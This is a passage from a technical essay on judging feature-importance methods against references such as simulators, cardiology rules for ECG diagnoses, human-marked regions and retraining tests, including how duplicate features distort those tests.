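The selector's failure may be less serious than it looks. D'Agostino and colleagues had it choose 11 features, and Wojtas and Chen designed the method to predict from only the chosen ones. An error of 0.077 leaves about 0.6 percent of the variance unexplained (0.077² = 0.006). At least five active features were not chosen, so they probably add very little to the prediction. If fewer than 11 features matter noticeably, the method has to fill the remaining places with features that hardly matter, and choosing an inert one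 barely reduces accuracy.

All of these results come from the easier version of the problem. In the harder version, all 21 features affect the target. The lowest test error among nine models there was 0.745, so none of them had learned enough for its feature ranking to be very useful.

### Whether a slope-based reference favours the kernel network

D'Agostino and colleagues also measured the average absolute difference between each model's scores and the reference scores, and the kernel network had the smallest. But its score resembles the reference more closely than the other models' scores do. On this dataset its precision matrix had only one eigenvalue clearly above zero, so its output depends on a single weighted sum of the features:

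f(x) = h(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₂₁x₂₁).

The slope in feature d is h′ · v_d, where h′ is the slope of h. The average absolute slope is therefore |v_d| times a number that is the same for every feature. With one large eigenvalue, the kernel network's eigenvector score is also |v_d| times a constant. If the network has learned the simulator's function, its scores match the reference exactly after rescaling.

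Impurity and gain importance instead follow each feature's contribution to variance. If h is nearly linear and the features are independent with equal variance, those contributions are proportional to v_d². The table shows the scores for three features, with each set divided by its largest value.

| Feature | Weight | Reference and kernel score | Variance-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
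| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The variance-based scores have an average error of 0.14, even though they rank the features correctly and could come from a tree ensemble that had learned the function perfectly. The reference favours the kernel network in this comparison. Using rank correlation would remove that advantage here, but not for a strongly curved function, where slopes and variances can rank the features differently, as they do in Friedman's formula. The same simulator could supply a second reference based on variance. The five inert features are a fairer test because both definitions give them zero importance.

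A simulator has an advantage over most other standards because its reference is causal. Changing a feature changes the output by the measured amount, though only inside the simulator. This one uses potential flow, a simplified theory that treats water as having no viscosity, so a feature that mainly affects friction could matter more for a real ship than for the simulated one.

### Heart recordings and cardiologists' rules

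An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In each beat, a small P wave appears as the upper chambers activate, then a sharp QRS complex as the main pumping chambers activate, and then a T wave as those chambers recover. A standard recording has 12 leads, which show the same beat from different directions.

Mehari, Sundar and colleagues, in *ECG Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), compared importance rankings with the diagnostic rules in a cardiology textbook. For each of three conditions, they combined the patients' recordings with an equal number from healthy people.

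| Condition | What goes wrong | Features in the rule | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree AV block | The signal reaches the main chambers late | 1, the PR interval | 1,592 |
| Right bundle branch block | The signal can't use the right-hand pathway | 7, including QRS duration | 1,074 |
| Left bundle branch block | The signal can't use the left-hand pathway | 14, including QRS duration | 1,072 |

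A program extracted more than 772 measurements from each recording, and the researchers kept 117 that a cardiologist would typically consider. They applied SHAP, LIME and permutation importance to forests, boosted trees, logistic regression and neural networks. They also tested the built-in scores of forests, logistic regression and Gaussian processes, as well as five methods that need no predictive model. One of these, the chi-square test, scores each feature separately by how strongly it is associated with the diagnosis.

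SHAP, LIME, the chi-square test and the built-in scores of forests and logistic regression all worked well by the textbook's standard, but permutation importance generally did poorly. Correlated features may be one reason, because the model can still use the others when one is shuffled. For left bundle branch block, 28 features outside the rule had an absolute correlation of at least 0.7 with a feature in it. This explanation doesn't work for AV block, where no feature was that strongly correlated with the PR interval.

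The good result for logistic regression is surprising, because Mehari and colleagues describe its score as the exponential of each weight. Weights of 2, 0 and −2 would then score 7.4, 1 and 0.14, so a feature with no effect would rank above one with a strong negative effect. Ranking features by the absolute value of their weights would avoid this.

Telling one disease from good health is easier than a cardiologist's real task, so Aston, Mehari and colleagues, in *Multi-Class ECG Feature Importance Rankings* (2022), compared four groups at once. They used 500 recordings from each of the three conditions and 500 from healthy people, and ranked the features that separate each group from the other three. They scored the top five features of each ranking, giving more weight to higher places, and a ranking scored 100 if all five were in the rule. A second score also accepted features that had a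 correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with a feature in the rule. For the healthy group, they used the 18 features that appear in any of the three rules as the standard.

The table shows the score for the rule alone, then the score when correlated features are also accepted. The last row gives the expected score of a random ranking, calculated here from the number of accepted features among the 117.

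| Method | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, impurity importance | 60 / 100 | 0 / 80 | 80 / 87 |
| Forest, permutation | 93 / 100 | 27 / 80 | 60 / 60 |
| Forest, SHAP | 47 / 87 | 0 / 60 | 80 / 80 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 60 / 100 | 33 / 67 | 60 / 60 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 40 / 67 | 27 / 87 | 33 / 40 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 67 |
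| Gaussian process | 53 / 53 | 27 / 27 | 40 / 40 |
| Chi-square test | 53 / 87 | 0 / 60 | 60 / 93 |
| Random ranking | 6 / 10 | 12 / 26 | 15 / 30 |

No method was best for every group. When only features in the rule counted, permutation importance scored highest of the 16 methods for right bundle branch block, although it did poorly in the other study. For left bundle branch block, six methods had no feature from the rule in their top five. Counting correlated features as well raised the forest's score from 0 to 80, so whether they counted mattered more for this group than the choice of method.

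The rule for AV block uses only one feature, the PR interval, and 11 of the 16 methods ranked it first. The Gaussian process ranked it second. Logistic regression ranked it fifth with SHAP and eighth with LIME, and the neural network ranked it 33rd and 36th, respectively. Aston and colleagues don't report how accurately the models classified the recordings, so it is unclear whether the network failed to learn to use the PR interval or SHAP and LIME failed to show that it had.

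### Where the cardiologist and the model can both be right

The textbook rule for AV block is a PR interval above 200 milliseconds and does not involve the QRS complex. Yet QRS duration was in the top five for all 12 methods that remained after Aston and colleagues set aside logistic regression and the neural network. The design of the dataset probably explains this. Two of the other three groups have a bundle branch block, which widens the QRS complex, and the researchers excluded recordings with more than one of the four labels. A wide QRS complex was therefore strong evidence that a recording was not in the AV block group. The models could use it to rule out AV block, although a cardiologist has no reason to, because a patient can have both conditions.

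Some measurements or labels also conflict with the 200-millisecond rule. The PR interval alone had an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a random AV block recording had a longer interval than a random recording from the other groups 89 percent of the time. If every label had followed the rule exactly, the figure would have been 100 percent. Because of these conflicts, a model can legitimately use other features as well.

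For left bundle branch block, both studies found that features of the T wave and the neighbouring part of the trace ranked high, although the rule uses only the QRS complex. The condition also affects the T wave, because when the main chambers activate in an abnormal order, they recover in an abnormal order too. The height of the T wave in one chest lead was in the top five for 13 of the 16 methods and had an AUC of 0.97. The depth of the Q wave in the same lead, which the rule uses, had an AUC of only 0.77. The two measurements had a correlation of −0.82.

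Cardiologists still have a good reason to leave out the T wave, because many other heart problems also change it. These datasets contained only two or four groups of people. A T wave that identifies left bundle branch block among four groups may be a poor sign of it among the more than 150 conditions that cardiologists can diagnose from an electrocardiogram. Adding patients with other causes of T-wave changes would test this. If the T wave then fell in the ranking and QRS duration rose, the earlier disagreement would have come from the choice of patients.

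Mehari and colleagues also point out that textbooks may give sufficient conditions for a diagnosis instead of listing every change the disease causes. A high score for a feature in the textbook's conditions is therefore good evidence that the feature is a real sign of the disease, but a high score for any other feature is little evidence for or against the ranking.

### Regions that people have marked

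For images and raw signals, people can mark where the evidence lies instead of writing a rule that names features. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, used recordings with a label for every heartbeat. They trained a convolutional network to classify eight-second stretches as normal or as containing one of two kinds of premature beat. They checked whether 11 importance methods marked the premature beats, using only stretches that the network had classified correctly with more than 90 percent confidence.

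The first score in the table is the overlap between the marked points and the premature beats, divided by the total area the two cover together. The second is how often the single most important point fell inside a premature beat. For the third, which needs no labels, the researchers flattened small windows of the signal, starting once with the most important and once with the least important, and measured how much faster the correct prediction collapsed in the first case.

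| Method | Overlap | Top point inside | Effect of flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.11 | 19% | 0.00 |
| Plain gradients | 0.19 | 36% | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.12 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 68% | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 70% | 0.89 |

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients were equally good at finding the windows that the network depended on, but Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice as large. A map gets a higher overlap score for covering the whole beat, even if the network uses only part of it. Suppose a premature beat covers 200 points and the network uses 80 of them. The test takes as many points from the map as the beat contains, so a map that correctly marks those 80 must also mark 120 others. If those 120 fall outside the beat, the overlap is 80 / (200 + 200 − 80) = 0.25, even though the map has found everything the network uses. Grad-CAM avoids this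 penalty because its maps are broad and smooth.

The labels may also put some of the evidence in the wrong place. A premature beat is abnormal partly because it comes early, so the short gap before it is informative, but Suh and colleagues assign half of that gap to the normal beat before it. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation had identical scores to four decimal places on all three measures, probably because the software computed the same map for both.

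Medical images gave lower overlaps. Zhang and colleagues applied six methods to two convolutional networks. Overlaps with radiologists' outlines ranged from 0.08 to 0.15 for lung nodules and from 0.05 to 0.13 for pancreatic tumours. Overlaps ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 when the task was to tell natural scenes from urban ones. Small targets are harder to match, and the medical results are hard to judge without the score of a random map. Zhang and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as more reliable on the medical images, but in their own results it had the lowest overlap of the six methods on both medical datasets with both networks.

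The pancreas data may also be biased, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the 281 scans with tumours came from one collection and the 80 healthy scans from another. A network could learn to recognise the collection by its image quality and ignore the tumour. A map that missed the tumour would then describe that network accurately. Retraining on healthy and diseased scans from the same hospital would show whether this had happened.

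### Agreement with earlier research

Researchers often support a ranking by noting that its top features make scientific sense. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes a random forest that detects blocked heart arteries from 73 features of an electrocardiogram. On 3,287 patients it had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for practising physicians. Its top feature by SHAP came from lead III, which faces the lower wall of the heart, and the next two came from lead aVL, which faces the opposite side. Clinicians have long known that a blockage affecting the lower wall causes early changes in aVL, so the review presents the ranking as support for that principle.

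The match is encouraging, but the reviewers could see the ranking before deciding which principle it supported. Cardiology has many known signs, so a different top three might have matched another one. The test would be stricter if the reviewers wrote down the features they expected before seeing the ranking.

A count of matches should also be compared with chance. *Left ventricular hypertrophy detection using electrocardiographic signal* ranked 24 wave heights by how strongly each differs between people with and without a thickened heart muscle. Five of the top six also appear in at least one set of clinical criteria. If those criteria used 12 of the 24 wave heights, a random ranking would have at least five matches in its top six about 8 percent of the time. If they used 18, the chance would be 52 percent.

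Rankings can be checked in a similar way against known genetics. Li and colleagues developed deep feature selection to study enhancers, stretches of DNA that can raise a gene's activity from a distance, and promoters, where the cell starts copying a gene. Active promoters usually carry a chemical mark called H3K4me3, while enhancers tend to carry more of another mark, H3K4me1. If a model separates enhancers from promoters accurately but its ranking puts both marks near the bottom, the ranking needs an explanation. It isn't necessarily wrong, because active promoters carry other marks that may supply the same information. If researchers used H3K4me3 and H3K4me1 to label the DNA, finding them at the top proves very little.

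A list of known gene interactions would allow a more systematic test. Some genes, called regulators, switch others on or off. An analyst could train a forest and a boosted ensemble to predict one gene's activity from the activity of all the regulators, rank the regulators in each model, and repeat this for many genes. Each model's score would be how often regulators confirmed by laboratory experiments appear near the top of its rankings.

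Such a list is bound to be incomplete, so the test is too harsh. Suppose a model's top ten regulators for a gene include four confirmed ones. If the list contains only half of the real interactions, the true number could be around eight. Also, when regulators rise and fall together, a model can predict a gene well from a regulator that has no effect on it. The test that mixed ten breast cancer genes with 40 shuffled ones avoids both problems, because a shuffled gene can't carry information or stand in for a real one. But picking out shuffled genes is much easier than telling a true regulator from a correlated one.

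### Keeping the top features and retraining

When nobody knows which features should matter, a researcher can test whether a model does well with only the features that a ranking puts first. *Local MDI+* (2025) applies this method to 12 public datasets. It trains a random forest and scores every feature for every training example. In each example, it keeps the 10 percent of features with the highest scores and replaces the rest with their averages over the dataset. It then trains a new forest on the altered examples and measures its accuracy on unaltered test examples. It repeats the procedure with 20 percent of the features, 30 percent, and so on.

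As with shuffled data, the original forest might do badly on the altered examples only because they are unlike its training data. A new forest trained on the altered examples can adapt to them, so a loss of accuracy is easier to attribute to the missing information.

The researchers compared four methods, including their own. Local MDI+ turns each split in a tree into a yes-or-no feature and fits a penalised linear model to these and the original features. It then credits each original feature with the part of the prediction that comes from its terms. Local MDI instead adds up the impurity decreases along an example's path through the tree. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 4.

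| Features kept | Local MDI+ | LIME | TreeSHAP | Local MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.25 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 3.75 |
| Top 20% | 1.17 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 3.83 |
| Top 30% | 1.00 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 3.75 |
| Top 40% | 1.08 | 2.33 | 3.08 | 3.50 |

The order was the same when the researchers replaced the forests with gradient boosting, to which Local MDI doesn't apply. The results were consistent across 12 datasets, with 20 runs on each, but they come from the inventors of the winning method. Average places don't show the size of the differences, which were largest when the forests kept few features. The researchers didn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy a random 40 percent of the features would have preserved.

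Keeping different features in each example could reveal the target, as it did with the digit selectors, because a retrained forest could predict the target from which values have been averaged out. Testing on unaltered examples protects against this, because a forest that relied on that pattern would do badly without it. Altering the test examples in the same way would give such a forest a better score.

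Retraining tests a claim about the data, not about the original model. De Marchi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts as well as possible but uses a feature it doesn't need. Replacing that feature's values makes the model's predictions worse, so the feature appears important. A model retrained without the feature can predict just as well, so retraining gives the feature a score of zero. They conclude that only full retraining is guaranteed to pick out the features that belong in the formula. Their proof assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out duplicate features.

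### How duplicate features defeat the test

Suppose again that Y = X + 0.6·Z, where X and Z are independent with variance 1, and the dataset contains two identical copies of X, called X₁ and X₂. As with the two left-hand segments of the calculator display, removing one copy and retraining does not reduce accuracy, so the test gives X₁ zero importance.

Removing more features doesn't fix the problem. The variance of Y is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. X accounts for 74 percent of it and Z for 26 percent. The table compares two rankings by the share of variance a retrained model can explain.

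| Ranking | After keeping only the top two | After removing the top two |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, Z | 74% | 26% |
| X₁, Z, X₂ | 100% | 74% |

If an analyst keeps the top features, a better ranking should give a higher figure, so the second ranking comes out ahead. If the analyst removes them instead, a better ranking should cause a bigger loss, so the first comes out ahead. *Local MDI+* keeps the top features, while Katakam removed them in tests on income and credit card records, so their results aren't directly comparable.

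Keeping the top features favors rankings that avoid redundant features, which is useful for choosing a short list of medical tests. Removing them favors rankings that find every copy of the same information, which an auditor needs when checking whether a model could still infer a person's race from other columns.

Neither version can show which copy the original model used, because a retrained forest does equally well with either column. Finding out requires changing the original model's inputs.

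Scoring the copies as one group settled the disagreement between models, and it also removes the conflict between the two versions. The X group alone explains 74 percent of the variance and Z alone explains 26 percent. Removing the X group leaves 26 percent and removing Z leaves 74 percent, so both versions rank X first. When features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the ranking can depend on how the analyst groups them.
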